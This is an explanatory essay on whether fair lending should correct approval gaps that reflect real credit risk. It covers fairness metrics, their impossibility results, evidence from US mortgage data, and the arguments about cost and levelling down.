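# Should fair lending correct inequalities that reflect real credit risk, and who should decide?

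## What does it mean to say that a lending inequality reflects real risk?

Fair lending is the area of law and policy that deals with discrimination in who gets a loan and at what price. In the United States it rests mainly on the Fair Housing Act of 1968, which applies to mortgage lenders among others, and the Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974, which applies to anyone who extends credit. Congress passed the 1974 act after hearing testimony about practices such as requiring a single woman to find a male co-signer for her mortgage (Kumar, Hines and Dickerson, *Equalizing Credit Opportunity in Algorithms*, 2022). Both statutes forbid discrimination based on a protected characteristic, such as race, religion or sex.

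Lenders approve some groups less often than others. Prejudice and mistakes may explain part of this. But groups can also differ in credit risk, the chance that a borrower will not repay as agreed, and then even a lender with no prejudice and a good statistical model will usually approve them at different rates. Philosophers, economists, computer scientists and lawyers disagree about whether fairness ever requires lenders to shrink a gap caused by differences in risk, and about who should decide. Much of the disagreement is about what it means to call a gap "real", which depends on how lenders make decisions.

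### From a prediction to a decision

Lenders now commonly use a statistical model to estimate, from an applicant's records, the chance that the applicant will repay a loan. The lender picks a cutoff, approves applicants whose estimated chance is at or above it, and refuses the rest.

A hypothetical lender offers only one product, a $10,000 loan. It earns $1,000 if the borrower repays and loses $4,000 if the borrower defaults. If an applicant's chance of repaying is p, the lender's expected profit is p × $1,000 − (1 − p) × $4,000, or $5,000p − $4,000. This is zero when p is 0.8, since four repaid loans cover the loss from one default. The cutoff is therefore 80%, and the lender loses money on average by lending to applicants below it.

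In general, the cutoff equals the loss on a default divided by the sum of that loss and the gain on a repaid loan. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, derive a rule of this kind from the costs and benefits of each possible decision. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, stress that the cutoff depends on the lender's costs and not on how risk is distributed among applicants. A lender with mostly safe applicants should therefore use the same cutoff as one with mostly risky applicants if both gain the same amount from a repaid loan and lose the same amount on a default.

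The invented figures are not far from ones that researchers have used with real scores. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, studied about 300,000 American credit scores from 2003. At a score of 620, a common cutoff for the best loan rates, 82% of people avoided a serious default on any of their accounts over the next year and a half to two years. A lender that breaks even there loses about 4.6 times as much on a default as it earns on a repaid loan, against four times in the invented case. (The chance of default on one particular new loan was much lower, around 2%, so the comparison is loose.)

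Corbett-Davies and Goel list some of the formula's limits. A lender may be averse to risk, or may not have enough capital to fund everyone above the cutoff. The formula also includes only the lender's financial gains and losses, not the applicant's. Kozodoi, Jacob and Lessmann (2021), in *Fairness in Credit Scoring*, point out that a person refused a loan they would have repaid misses a chance to get ahead, while a person who defaults ends up in debt and finds it harder to borrow again.

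### Two groups, one cutoff

Suppose the lender now has 2,000 applicants, 1,000 from group A and 1,000 from group B. The model sorts them into three bands, and its predictions are accurate for both groups. In the 85% band, for example, 85 of every 100 applicants from either group would repay.

| Chance of repaying | Expected profit per loan | Applicants in group A | Applicants in group B | Decision at an 80% cutoff |
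|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | $750 | 600 | 300 | Approve |
| 85% | $250 | 300 | 300 | Approve |
| 70% | −$500 | 100 | 400 | Refuse |

The lender approves 900 applicants in group A (90%) and 600 in group B (60%). It expects to earn $525,000 from group A and $300,000 from group B, or $825,000 in all. Given what it knows about each applicant, it could not expect to earn more by making different decisions.

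The approval gap is 30 percentage points, but the gap in risk is much smaller. If the lender approved everybody, 895 people in group A (89.5%) and 820 in group B (82.0%) would repay, a difference of 7.5 points. The cutoff magnifies this difference because lending is all or nothing rather than proportional to the chance of repaying, so a person with a 70% chance gets no loan.

Most of the people the lender refuses would have repaid, including 280 of the 400 refused in group B. The claim that this gap reflects real risk is therefore fairly modest. It means that the lender could not use the information it had to tell the 280 from the 120 who would not have repaid, and that lending to all 400 would have lost money. Risk in this sense depends partly on the borrowers and partly on what lenders know about them, so a lender with better information might split the band and approve many of these applicants.

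### Four sources of a gap

Suppose an outsider learns only that a lender approves group B less often. At least four different things could lie behind it.

One is prejudice. Suppose the lender dislikes group B and secretly requires a 90% chance of repayment before approving anyone in it. The lender now refuses the 300 people in B's middle band, so the group's approval rate drops to 30% and the lender gives up $75,000. Economists call this taste-based discrimination, after the work of Gary Becker, and identify it by the decision-maker's willingness to sacrifice profit. Corbett-Davies and Goel distinguish it from statistical discrimination, in which someone uses group membership itself as a predictor. A car insurer does this when it charges men more because men have more accidents, and it can do so without disliking men. In the two-group example, the lender would gain nothing from statistical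 discrimination, since group membership adds no information about repayment beyond what the band already provides.

Faulty data can produce the same pattern without ill will. The records may misstate who repaid, come from a sample unlike current applicants, or leave out relevant information. Kumar and colleagues mention people who have no credit history but pay their rent on time.

Coarse data are a subtler case, because predictions can be accurate on average and still mislead. Suppose the two groups live in separate neighbourhoods, and the lender can see only an applicant's neighbourhood and whether the applicant belongs in the top band. In B's neighbourhood, the 700 people outside the top band repay at an average rate of 76.4%, so the lender refuses them all. In A's neighbourhood, the 400 people outside the top band average 81.3%, so it approves them all. Both averages are correct, but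 the lender refuses 300 people in group B who individually clear the cutoff and approves 100 people in group A who fall short of it. Corbett-Davies and Goel connect this mechanism to redlining, the illegal practice of refusing credit by neighbourhood, and note that a lender can do it on purpose or through inexperience.

Even without prejudice or bad data, a gap may remain because the groups really do differ. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, distinguish the traits a decision-maker cares about from the data it has. Anyone who treats a gap in the data as a gap in the traits is assuming that "what you see is what you get". Hertweck, Heitz and Loi (2020), in *On the Moral Justification of Statistical Parity*, add an earlier stage, in which schooling, family money and connections shape what people become, given their innate potential.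 They call the inequalities that arise at this stage "life's bias" and leave open whether they are unjust.

A real difference in credit risk may or may not result from wrongdoing. Suppose employers have long refused to promote people from group B. Members of the group then have lower pay and smaller savings, so an unexpected bill more often pushes them into default. The lender's prediction is correct, but the group's risk is higher because employers wronged its members. Now suppose group B is people in their twenties, who have small savings because they haven't been working long. The prediction is again correct, but it is hard to see that anyone has done anything wrong.

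The dispute in this field is about real differences in credit risk, both those with an unjust cause and those without one. Hardly anyone defends prejudice or bad data, and a lender that gets rid of them will often make more money. A risk-based inequality is a difference in approval or price that follows from a real difference in credit risk. To correct it, a lender has to depart from decisions based on predicted risk alone so that the inequality shrinks, and somebody has to bear the cost. In practice, prejudice, bad data and real risk differences are mixed together, and it is hard to measure how much of any actual gap reflects real risk.

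American lawyers also distinguish disparate treatment from disparate impact. Disparate treatment means treating an applicant differently because of a protected characteristic. Disparate impact means disproportionate harm to a protected group from a rule that is neutral on its face, and under some statutes it is unlawful unless the lender can justify the rule. In a disparate impact case, according to Kumar and colleagues, the plaintiff usually begins by identifying a specific policy and showing that it disproportionately harms a protected group. The lender replies that the policy serves a legitimate business need, and the plaintiff can then answer that the lender refused a less discriminatory alternative. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) reports that creditworthiness is the only business reason courts have accepted as justifying a disparity in lending.

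A single 80% cutoff is not disparate treatment, because the lender applies it to everyone. It does produce a disparity, since group B's approval rate is two-thirds of group A's, below the four-fifths ratio often used as a rule of thumb in employment cases. The lender would answer that the bands measure creditworthiness. It could add that courts generally expect a comparison of qualified applicants, and that it approved every applicant above the cutoff in both groups. Setting a lower cutoff for group B to close the gap would be disparate treatment, because the lender would be deciding by group membership. Put this way, neither disparate treatment nor disparate impact depends on why group B is riskier.

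### Measuring fairness

Computer scientists have proposed many statistical measures of fairness, but they disagree about which lending outcome to call "positive". Hardt and colleagues use the term for repayment, so for them a false positive is a loan to someone who defaults. Corbett-Davies and Goel use it for the bad outcome, so a false positive in lending is a refusal to someone who would have repaid. The same measure therefore appears as equal true positive rates in the first paper and equal false positive rates in the second. To avoid this confusion, this section calls the people affected by a lender's errors "refused repayers" and "approved defaulters".

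With one cutoff, the two-group example gives these results:

| Measure | What must be equal | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal approval rates | Share of all applicants approved | 90.0% | 60.0% |
| Equal opportunity measure | Share of would-be repayers approved | 92.2% | 65.9% |
| Equalized odds | The line above, and also the share of would-be defaulters approved | 71.4% | 33.3% |
| Predictive parity | Share of approved borrowers who repay | 91.7% | 90.0% |
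| Calibration | Repayment rate among people with the same predicted chance | As predicted | As predicted |

A lender can check whether approval rates are equal, a measure computer scientists also call demographic parity, without any information about repayment. Hardt and colleagues count that as a defect. A lender could satisfy the measure by choosing carefully in one group and at random in the other. A lender with perfect foresight, who approved everyone who would repay and no one else, would fail it because in the example it would approve 89.5% of group A and 82.0% of group B.

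Their own proposal, the equal opportunity measure, requires the lender to approve the same share of applicants who would repay in each group. Group A has 895 such applicants, and the lender approves 825 of them. Group B has 820, and the lender approves 540. An applicant who would repay therefore has about a one in three chance of refusal in group B, against one in thirteen in group A. Equalized odds is a stricter version that adds the same requirement for applicants who would default.

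Anyone can compute these shares for an invented population, but a real lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid. It has to guess at those outcomes to estimate the equal opportunity measure.

Predictive parity avoids most of that trouble because it concerns only borrowers who got loans. In group A, 825 of 900 repay, and in group B, 540 of 600. Group B's approved borrowers default slightly more often, but this doesn't show that the lender was more lenient with them, since both groups faced the same cutoff. Group A has more people far above the cutoff, which raises its average repayment rate. Statisticians call this the problem of inframarginality, and its effect can be much larger than in this example. *A Simple, Statistically Robust Test of Discrimination* (2024) gives a stylised case in which a uniform 50% cutoff yields repayment rates of 71% in one group and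 64% in the other. For this reason, Coots and colleagues compare the lender's profit on each group instead of default rates.

Each fairness measure rests on a moral assumption about what lenders owe applicants. Kozodoi and colleagues, for instance, think equalized odds suits lending best. But a lender usually cannot satisfy all the measures at once.

### Why the measures conflict

Suppose the lender equalizes approval rates by approving 300 of the 400 people in group B's bottom band, chosen at random. Both groups now have a 90% approval rate, and the shares of would-be repayers approved are nearly equal, at 92.2% in group A and 91.5% in group B. But only 750 of the 900 people approved in group B repay, so the repayment rate among approved borrowers is 91.7% in group A and 83.3% in group B. The lender also now approves 83.3% of group B's would-be defaulters, up from a third, compared with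 71.4% of group A's. Its expected profit falls by $150,000, to $675,000.

The lender could equalize approval rates more cheaply by refusing the 300 people in group A's middle band. This would bring both groups to 60% and cost $75,000, but it would leave nobody in group B better off. Valdrighi and colleagues distinguish fairness measures that permit this kind of levelling down from those that depend only on how the worst-off group fares. Under the second kind, the lender has no reason to take loans away from group A.

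Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, showed that in general no rule can satisfy every measure of fairness at once. The background was a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were far more likely than white ones to have been labelled high-risk. The developer replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Chouldechova showed that if a high-risk label is equally accurate for two groups that reoffend at different rates, the tool's error rates must differ between them. In the data, the recorded reoffending rates were 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants.

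The argument carries over to lending with a little bookkeeping. For any group, let r be the share of applicants who would repay, t the share of those repayers whom the lender approves, and v the share of approved borrowers who repay. Approved repayers then make up t × r of all applicants. Among approved borrowers there are (1 − v)/v defaulters for every repayer. Multiply the two to get the approved defaulters, divide by the would-be defaulters, who are 1 − r of all applicants, and the result is the share of would-be defaulters approved, f:

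f = r/(1 − r) × (1 − v)/v × t

This is true by definition, for any lender and any rule. If t is 80% and v is 90% in both groups, then f is 75.8% in group A, where r is 89.5%, and 40.5% in group B, where r is 82.0%. When two groups repay at different rates, at least one of t, v and f must differ between them, unless the lender never approves a defaulter.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result about the predictions themselves, before anyone applies a cutoff. Three conditions can all hold only if the groups have equal repayment rates or the predictions are perfect: the predictions are calibrated in each group, the average prediction for people who would repay is the same in both groups, and so is the average for people who would default.

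If predictions are calibrated, a group's average predicted chance of repayment equals its actual repayment rate, r. That average combines the repayers' average prediction, s, and the defaulters' average, d, weighted by their shares of the group, so r = r × s + (1 − r) × d. Rearranging gives r × (1 − s + d) = d. If s and d are the same for both groups, r must also be the same, unless every repayer scores 100% and every defaulter scores 0%, which makes the bracket zero. In the two-group example, repayers average 90.2% in group A and 83.4% in group B, while group A's defaulters average 83.6%. Group A's defaulters are therefore rated slightly safer on average than group B's repayers, even though every prediction is calibrated.

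Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that a method can come close to meeting all three conditions only when the groups' repayment rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. They note that the theorem applies to human decision-makers as well as algorithms.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* quotes Ben Green and Lily Hu, who object that calling a clash of statistics an impossibility of fairness "is mistaking the map for the territory". Their objection seems right in that the theorems leave open which measures matter morally, if any do. But the theorems do show that a lender will always fail some measure when groups of borrowers repay at different rates, so failing one is not proof of wrongdoing.

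The choice also affects profit. In the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues used, a single cutoff for all races yielded 99.3% of the maximum possible profit, compared with 92.8% under the equal opportunity measure and 69.8% under equal approval rates.

Hardt and colleagues also proved a result that bears directly on the four sources, using two imaginary worlds. In one, a person's wealth determines whether they repay, and wealth happens to differ by race. In the other, repayment differs by race directly, and the best predictor relies partly on race, perhaps through a stand-in such as the language a family speaks at home. Only the second looks like profiling, but both worlds produce exactly the same statistics on race, repayment and predictions, so no test that uses only those statistics can distinguish them. The statistics also don't show the history behind a gap. The figures for groups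 A and B would be the same whether employers had spent decades underpaying group B or group B were merely young.

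## How much of the gap between groups is a real difference in risk?

In the two-group example, a table gives each applicant's chance of repaying, but researchers who study actual lenders have to infer it from applications, decisions and missed payments. Most of their evidence comes from American mortgages, because the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975 requires most lenders to report the applications they receive, including each applicant's race, ethnicity and sex. Until 2018 the reports left out credit scores and much of the other information lenders use.

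The raw differences are large. In *Measuring Fairness in the U.S. Mortgage Market*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, Elzayn, Freyaldenhoven and colleagues (2025) matched about 39 million mortgages from 2004 to 2021 with the borrowers' payment records. Within two years, 8.3% of Black borrowers and 5.5% of Hispanic borrowers had fallen at least 90 days behind, compared with 2.3% of White borrowers. In every state, lenders turned down Black applicants more often than White applicants, and the Black borrowers they approved defaulted more often. It is hard to tell how much of the difference in denials follows from a difference in risk.

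### The Boston study and its critics

Economists still measure new results against a study from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, which Alicia Munnell and colleagues published in 1996. Minority applicants in Boston had denial rates up to twice those of White applicants. Munnell's team collected details from credit reports and lenders' worksheets so that they could compare applicants with similar finances. Lenders still denied Black and Hispanic applicants about 8 percentage points more often, as Bhutta, Hizmo and Ringo (2024) recount in *How Much Does Racial Bias Affect Mortgage Lending?*

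A comparison like this works only if the researchers know everything relevant that the lender knew. If lenders also looked at savings, for example, and savings differed by race, some of the 8 points could be risk that the researchers didn't record. In 1998 James Berkovec and colleagues published a study of how loans had turned out. Such tests rely on the idea that if lenders hold Black applicants to a higher standard, the Black borrowers they approve should default less often than White borrowers. Berkovec's team found that Black borrowers were more than twice as likely to default.

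The two-group example shows why that reply is weak. With a single 80% cutoff, 8.3% of group A's approved borrowers default and 10.0% of group B's do. Now suppose a prejudiced lender turns away half of group B's middle band, 150 people with an 85% chance of repaying, but approves everyone in group A with the same chance. Group B's default rate falls to 8.3%, the same as group A's. Anyone comparing default rates would think that the even-handed lender was lenient towards group B and that the prejudiced one was fair. If the prejudiced lender turned away 100 people instead of 150, group B's default rate would be 9.0%, still higher than group A's, despite the discrimination.

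This is inframarginality again, because the averages include many borrowers who were never close to refusal. A better test would compare only the borrowers who were barely approved. In the example, these are the people in the middle band, and 15% of them default in either group when the lender uses one cutoff. Bhutta and colleagues also argue that default is a poor measure of profit when the government guarantees so many mortgages and when groups differ in how quickly they pay their loans off early.

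Paired tests avoid both difficulties by using invented applicants. Researchers contact lenders as two people with matching finances but different apparent race, so credit risk cannot explain a difference in response. Stephen Ross and colleagues reported in 2008 that unequal treatment occurred before the application stage. In a correspondence experiment published in 2016, Andrew Hanson and colleagues found that lenders sometimes failed to answer minority enquirers. Because these tests cover enquiries and not formal applications, they can show that discrimination happens but not how much of the denial gap it causes.

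A researcher can test software by submitting the same application twice with one detail changed. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) describes a test of four small open-source language models on 8,373 pairs of mortgage applications, built from real denials. The two applications in each pair had identical finances and differed only in neighbourhood, one mostly White and the other mostly minority. Telling the models to avoid bias did not reliably reduce the disparities and sometimes made them worse. The result is a reason for caution about using such models as underwriters, but it cannot help explain the decisions lenders have already made.

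### What fuller data show

Since 2018, most lenders have also had to report the applicant's credit score, debt payments relative to income, and the size of the loan relative to the home's value. They must also report the result of any automated underwriting system they used. These systems, run mainly by government-backed mortgage institutions such as Fannie Mae, estimate an application's risk and check whether it meets the rules of a loan programme. They are not allowed to use race or neighbourhood, and lenders can overrule them.

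Bhutta and colleagues used the confidential version of these reports, which covered nearly 9 million applications from 2018 and 2019. Lenders denied about 18% of Black applicants and 8% of White applicants. The gap in denials shrank as the researchers compared applicants who were more and more alike:

| What the comparison holds constant | Black–White gap (percentage points) | Hispanic–White gap (percentage points) |
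|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.0 | 3.1 |
| The automated recommendation | 4.3 | 2.0 |
| The recommendation, credit score, debts, loan-to-value ratio, income, lender, county and other details | 2.0 | 1.0 |

More than three-quarters of the Black–White gap is associated with recorded differences in finances. Black applicants' credit scores were on average about 40 points lower than White applicants'. If every lender had followed the automated recommendation, the gap would still have been about 9 percentage points.

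The remaining gap of 2 points is much smaller than the 8 points Munnell's team found. Bhutta and colleagues credit better compliance with fair lending law, and they doubt that even these 2 points are mostly discrimination. One reason is that the automated systems, which are not given applicants' race, recommended against Black applicants 1.5 points more often than against White applicants with the same recorded finances. The systems must have been responding to something missing from the reports, such as cash reserves. Also, among the 100 largest lenders, those that were stricter with White applicants had larger unexplained gaps for Black applicants, with a correlation of 0.63, and the most lenient lenders had gaps close to zero. Loans from the stricter lenders tended to perform better, which suggests that their extra demands screened out some risk.

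This is good evidence that unrecorded risk explains part of the remainder, but other causes may also contribute. A strict lender may ask for more documents and explanations, and each request gives its staff another chance to treat people differently. The argument from the automated systems is also weaker for Hispanic and Asian applicants. The systems treated them almost the same as White applicants with the same recorded finances, yet lenders still denied Hispanic applicants 1.0 percentage points more often and Asian applicants 1.4 percentage points more often.

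Including credit scores makes a big difference to results like these. García and Garriga (2026), in *The Determinants of Mortgage Denial Using Public Data*, used public reports, which omit the scores, to study more than 30 million applications to buy a home between 2018 and 2024. Lenders denied 27.2% of Black applicants and 12.1% of White applicants, and a gap of 7.8 percentage points remained after the researchers allowed for income, debts and the choice of lender. The abstract says observable characteristics explain at most 41% of the gap, but the text of the working paper gives 30%. The researchers caution that much of the remaining gap may reflect credit scores and savings. Their loans and years differ from those of Bhutta and colleagues, so the two estimates are not strictly comparable, but an unexplained gap in the public data is clearly a poor measure of discrimination.

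According to Bhutta and colleagues, a well-known comparison of in-person and algorithmic lenders has the same weakness, because it did not account for credit scores. In that comparison, reported in the National Bureau of Economic Research's *Minority Borrowers Pay More, Even under Algorithmic Lending*, in-person lenders rejected minority applicants about 6% more often than comparable applicants, while algorithmic lenders showed no difference. When Bhutta and colleagues accounted for credit scores, they found that the unexplained gaps at online lenders were at least as large as those at other lenders.

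### Why approvals change at the end of the month

More recent work suggests that part of the remaining gap does not reflect a difference in risk. In *Temporal Focal Points and Economic Outcomes*, Giacoletti, Heimer and Yu (2026) found that applications arrive steadily through the month but about half of all mortgages close in its last week. Early in the month, the approval rate for Black applicants was 2.4 percentage points lower than for White applicants with the same recorded finances and automated recommendation. By the end of the month, the difference had disappeared.

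An applicant's credit risk doesn't depend on the day of the month. Giacoletti and colleagues think the change over the month comes mainly from loan officers, who guide applications through the process and often have monthly targets. The change was larger, at 3 to 3.3 points, for officers who had closed relatively few loans the month before. Black applicants report more trouble with paperwork, property valuations and errors in their credit records, so they have more to gain when an officer makes an extra effort. In earlier data, loans to Black borrowers from the last week of the month also tended to perform relatively better, which one would not expect if officers were approving bad risks to meet their targets.

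A weakness of the study is that its records show when a loan closed, not when the lender approved it. If Black applicants' loans take longer to close because of paperwork, more of them will close at the end of the month, which would exaggerate the gap at the start. Giacoletti and colleagues estimate that borrowers' own reasons for closing late account for less than half of the change. That estimate does not rule out slow paperwork, which Giacoletti and colleagues include in their explanation. Still, Bhutta and colleagues found that lenders give minority borrowers poorer service, and it would be surprising if no borrower ever lost a loan as a result.

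### Six measures, one set of mortgages

Elzayn and colleagues tried to find borrowers who barely got approved by looking for people who had sent nearly identical applications to more than one lender and received both an approval and a denial. The reports contain no names, so the researchers used an algorithm to group similar applications, and they estimate that more than 92% of the groups were each one person. Among these borrowers, Black and Hispanic people defaulted more often than White people, so lenders were, if anything, applying a slightly lower standard to Black and Hispanic applicants.

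The paper also gives results for five other measures of fairness, and some support the opposite conclusion. Among people who applied more than once, got a mortgage and kept up the payments, Black borrowers were 6 percentage points less likely to have had every application approved. Black applicants also faced more denials than White applicants with the same recorded characteristics, although this gap varied more than sixfold depending on the characteristics and statistical method used.

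These findings can be reconciled, because a lender that uses one cutoff for everyone will refuse more would-be repayers in the riskier group, as in the two-group example. So the 6-point difference is not evidence of a double standard. Two other results are harder to explain if lenders consider only risk. Borrowers who barely qualified for approval should default equally often in every group, but they did not. Would-be defaulters from the riskier group should also be approved less often (33.3% against 71.4% in the example), but about 15% of the defaulters in each group had every application approved.

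Elzayn and colleagues conclude that lenders do not decide by default risk alone. Lenders may be trying to approve more minority borrowers, or they may consider sources of profit other than repayment. They may also be using models that underestimate Black applicants' risk, as the researchers' own model did when it left out race. None of these explanations suggests that lenders, on average, overestimate Black applicants' risk.

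### Thin credit records

Credit scores depend on a person's record of borrowing. Someone who has had one credit card and no mortgage has a thin record, so one late payment years ago can lower their score a lot, even though it does little to predict whether they will repay in the future.

In *How Costly is Noise?*, Blattner and Nelson (2021) used credit data on 50 million people to compare the accuracy of credit scores across groups. They estimated the risk of rejected mortgage applicants from how those applicants had handled other debts, such as car loans. The scores were 5 to 10% less accurate for poorer and minority applicants, according to Stanford HAI, the university's AI research institute. The main cause was these applicants' thin credit records. Changing the scoring formula, for instance by including race, would have done little to help.

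In the two-group example, suppose that fuller records let the lender split group B's bottom band, where 70% repay, into 200 people with a 90% chance of repaying and 200 with a 50% chance. The lender would approve the first 200, raising the group's approval rate from 60% to 80%. This would close two-thirds of the approval gap without changing anyone's chance of repaying, and the lender would expect to earn another $100,000. Better records can also hurt applicants. If half of group B's middle band turned out to have only a 75% chance, the lender would refuse 150 people whom it now approves.

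Better models may still help. In *Credit Scores*, Albanesi and Vamossy (2024) compared a widely used score with their own machine learning model. Their model was more accurate for young, low-income and minority borrowers because it worked better with poor data, and it ranked these groups higher than the widely used score did. This is in some tension with Blattner and Nelson's view that the records are the main obstacle, but both papers imply that some people with low scores are safer borrowers than they appear.

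Scores can also make a group look safer than it is. *Credit Access in the United States* (Bakker, DeLuca and colleagues, 2026) linked credit records to census and tax data for more than 25 million people. Among people aged 35 to 42 with a score of 650, 61% of Black people fell seriously behind on a debt or bill over the next four years, compared with 47% of White people. The company behind the score had reported no racial bias, but Bakker and colleagues show that this was mainly because it had guessed people's race from their postcodes. Blattner and Nelson found no such pattern among mortgage applicants, a more select group. Many of the missed payments in the wider population were on phone, energy and medical bills.

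When people have little credit history, a score can fail to identify the good borrowers in a group even while it understates the group's average risk. Raising every group member's score would fix neither problem. The lender would need information that separates safer borrowers from riskier ones.

### Missing outcomes

Researchers, like lenders, cannot see whether rejected applicants would have repaid. These missing outcomes can make measured risk too low or too high.

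Suppose loan officers approve 100 of the 400 people in group B's bottom band because they have savings that the records don't show, and 85 of them repay. The 300 people the lender refused would have repaid at a rate of only 65%, which makes the rate for the whole band 70%. Anyone who studies only the approved loans will estimate the band's repayment rate at 85% and understate its risk, because the officers picked the safest people.

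The opposite error can occur if a lender makes 20 trial loans to people from an unfamiliar group, each of whom has an 85% chance of repaying. By chance alone, five or more of the 20 will default about one time in six. If the lender then estimates their chance of repaying at 75% or less and stops lending to them, it never discovers its mistake. A lender that is too optimistic keeps lending and eventually learns from the defaults. Errors that make a group look too risky may therefore last longer than errors in its favour.

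Researchers have found only partial ways around this. Blattner and Nelson use car loans to learn something about rejected applicants, but a person can keep up with a car loan and still struggle with a mortgage. Elzayn and colleagues can follow people one lender refused and another approved, but not those every lender refused. A lender could get more direct evidence by approving some people below its cutoff and seeing whether they repay.

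### What share is real?

The best estimate for recent American mortgages is that differences in risk, as lenders measure it, account for at least three-quarters of the Black–White gap in denials, or about 7 of the 9 percentage points. The other 2 points are some mixture of unrecorded risk, uneven help with applications and discrimination, but it isn't yet clear how much each contributes. It is fairly safe to say that most of the gap is real in this sense. If lenders were putting too much weight on credit scores and debts, Black borrowers at the edge of approval would default less often than White ones, but they default more often.

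The 7-point gap could still change even if borrowers did not. Lenders often set tougher standards than the automated systems do. Bhutta and colleagues point out that these standards can affect minority applicants more, and doubt that all of this strictness is justified when the government bears most of the credit risk. The gap would probably also shrink if lenders had better records, and researchers disagree about how much could be gained by using better models with existing records.

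The estimate also covers only people who applied, had a credit score and received a decision. *Racial Disparities in the Mortgage Application Process*, which uses data from 2018 to 2024, covers the whole process, including withdrawn applications, and estimates that Black borrowers' odds of failing to get a mortgage are 61% higher. There is also little reason to assume that the same share holds for credit cards or business loans. Mortgage lenders are supervised unusually closely, and discrimination could account for more of the gap in less closely supervised markets.

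## What is the case for leaving risk-based inequalities alone?

Most of the Black–White gap in American mortgage denials comes from differences in measured risk, so stricter enforcement against prejudice would leave most of it in place. Some philosophers and economists think lenders should not try to shrink the part that comes from risk. They argue that risk is the right basis for deciding who gets a loan. They also argue that correction is costly and can leave some people worse off without helping anyone, and that governments are better placed than lenders to help disadvantaged people.

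### Risk as a relevant difference

Aristotle argued in the *Politics* that whoever hands out flutes should give the best ones to the best players, not to people of good birth or good looks. A flute is for playing, so skill at playing is the relevant difference. Similarly, a loan must be repaid, so the chance of repayment is relevant to who should get one, while race and family connections are not.

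A related modern idea is formal equality of opportunity, which holds that anyone may apply for an advantage and the best-qualified applicant should get it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* applies this ideal to banks. Under it, they should accept applications for investment loans from anyone and choose among them by expected profit. A lottery among applicants with different merits would violate the ideal, even though it would give everyone the same chance.

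In the two-group example, suppose the lender equalizes approval rates by approving 300 of the 400 people in group B's bottom band. It still refuses the 100 people in group A's bottom band, who have the same 70% chance of repaying. The lender could explain those refusals only by pointing to group membership.

But the lender could avoid that complaint by lowering the cutoff to 70% for everyone. It would then approve all 2,000 applicants, which would eliminate the gap while treating equally risky people alike. Its expected profit would fall by $250,000, to $575,000. The relevance of risk is a reason to rank applicants by it, but it doesn't determine how far down the ranking a lender should go. The 80% cutoff comes from the lender's costs, not from anything applicants deserve.

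People also disagree about what makes an applicant qualified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a law firm that hires the worse of two lawyers because that lawyer's wealthy friends will bring in business. The choice is more profitable, but it is debatable whether it is based on merit. The entry suggests that merit means advancing an enterprise's morally legitimate aims by permissible means. A bank that also aims to widen home ownership could then consider more than repayment, but if it ignored repayment, it would eventually run out of money to lend. So the dispute is partly about how much a lender should give up for its other aims, and who should bear the cost.

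### Who pays for the extra loans

Of the 300 extra people approved in group B, 210 would repay, earning the lender $210,000, and 90 would default, costing it $360,000. The lender could cover the $150,000 net loss by adding an up-front fee of $100 to each of the 1,500 loans it was already making. This is a cross-subsidy, in which safer borrowers pay more so that riskier ones can borrow or pay less.

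Members of group B hold 600 of those 1,500 loans, so they would pay $60,000, or 40% of the cost of a measure meant to help their group. The fee also doesn't depend on income. A low-paid member of group B who has never missed a payment would pay it, while a better-paid member who often misses payments might get one of the new loans. This is a problem for anyone whose reason for correcting the inequality is that group B is poorer.

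The cost depends on how much of the gap the lender closes. Halving it would require 150 extra loans and a $50 fee. With real applicants, the first half would probably cost less than the second, because the lender could start with people just below the cutoff. The cost also depends on the fairness measure. In the credit-score data that Hardt and colleagues used, equal opportunity cost much less than equal approval rates.

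The best reply is that the lender's accounts leave out what the loan does for the borrower. Each extra loan loses $500 on average. If people in the bottom band gain more than that on average, after subtracting the harm to those who default, the benefits exceed the loss. A 1% fee on a $10,000 loan may also matter much less to the people who pay it than a refusal does to someone who would have repaid. So the $150,000 is a reason against correction, but large enough benefits could outweigh it.

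### Levelling down

A lender can comply with a rule requiring equal approval rates without making any extra loans. It can level down by refusing all 300 people in group A's middle band. This would cost it $75,000, half the cost of lending more to group B. Nobody in group B would gain, and 255 of the 300 people refused would have repaid. The equal opportunity measure has the same weakness, since the lender could satisfy it by refusing about 277 of the 300, at a cost of roughly $69,000.

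The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Economics and Economic Justice* summarises Derek Parfit's 1995 levelling-down objection to egalitarianism. If equality is good in itself, there must be something good about making better-off people worse off even when nobody benefits, and Parfit found that hard to believe.

Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023), in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, show that standard software can have this effect without anyone intending it. Fairness methods usually try to equalize some figure between groups while losing as little accuracy as possible. Accuracy falls least when the software changes the decisions where the model's confidence is lowest, and both groups include such cases. The software therefore improves some results in the disadvantaged group and worsens some in the other. When they ran a method from an IBM toolkit on German credit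 data, it closed the gap between men and women partly by worsening results for men.

A related problem has come up in advertising. After a 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice over housing adverts, Meta built a system that adjusts bids for advertising space so that the people who see an advert better match the people eligible to see it. Meta also applies the system to adverts for jobs and credit. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, ran the same adverts with and without the system. It made audiences more balanced but raised the cost per person reached, so the same budget reached fewer people. The researchers also tried a method based on splitting the advertiser's budget, which reached more people in every group than Meta's system did.

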